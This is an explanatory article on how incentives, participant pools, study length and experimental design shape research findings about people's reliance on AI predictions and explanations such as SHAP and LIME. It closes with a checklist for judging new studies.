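Online participants who earn the same for any answer have little reason to check a model's predictions. Buçinca and colleagues paid a flat $5 for about ten minutes of decisions. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers. Under their scheme, a participant who copied the model on all 50 reviews would get 42 right and earn $2.10 in performance pay, while one who got 48 right would earn $3.40. Without the extra bonuses for high accuracy, the six additional correct answers would have added only 30 cents.

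Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on decision-making with AI that used paid online workers. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results, and eight did not mention pay. Among the few that varied the rewards, one found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake did not affect lay people's trust, at least over the small range it tested. Both may be right, because they measured different things in different tasks. Only five of the papers discussed how the researchers explained the pay scheme to participants, and a bonus that people don't understand is unlikely to change their behaviour.

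Low pay could exaggerate over-reliance, or hide the benefit of an explanation that takes effort to use. Professionals don't necessarily try harder, but a few cents can't give participants the reasons a doctor or fraud analyst has to care about a decision.

### Who takes part and for how long

Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review used lay people, and half of all the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. Lay people may miss a medically absurd reason that a doctor would notice, which would make an explanation look less useful than it is. They may also gain more from a model because they do so badly alone. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real model.

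Most of the experiments were also short. People spent 13 minutes on average on Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, or about 17 seconds per review. That gave them little time to learn how LIME highlights relate to a model's mistakes, and too little to get bored or lose skills by relying on the model. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes with experience, so a short study could underestimate or overestimate the benefit to someone who uses SHAP every day.

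### What controlled experiments can isolate

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that testing an explanation's practical value takes a real task, real data, real users and a sound statistical design. A sound design is harder to achieve when the task, data and users are real. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, describes the logistical problems of the fraud experiments, for which analysts had to take time from their regular work. Only three analysts were available, so even a larger budget could not have provided 100 analysts per arm.

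A more realistic study also makes it harder to identify what caused a result. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed so much at once in their second experiment that nobody can tell which change altered the results.

With lay people, researchers can change one thing at a time. Vasconcelos and colleagues could therefore show in their maze experiments that difficulty and reward each affect over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues could replace LIME's highlights with hand-picked ones and keep everything else the same. Experiments like these are the best way to find out why an explanation works or fails, though the size of the effect may differ in a hospital or a bank.

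The two kinds of study are more useful together. After the fraud experiments, the researchers described on AIhub began their next project, on matching papers with peer reviewers, with a simplified task and substitute users. This is a sensible way to discard weak ideas with little effort, but it can't prove that an explanation will work in practice. Buçinca and colleagues' results show that success in a simplified task can be a very poor guide to that.

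### A checklist for reading a new study

1. Which method produced the explanation: SHAP, LIME, model coefficients or a person?
2. Is there a prediction-only arm, and do both arms show the same confidence information?
3. How accurate were people alone and the model alone, and did the team beat both?
4. Did participants make the decision, or only predict the model's output and rate the explanation?
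5. Do the researchers report correct and wrong predictions separately, and how do they define over-reliance?
6. How many people were in each arm, how many wrong predictions did they see, and how large an effect could the study have missed?
7. Did the share of mistakes, the feedback and the rewards resemble those in real use?
8. Did the participants know the task as well as the intended users, and did they have time to learn how to use the explanations?
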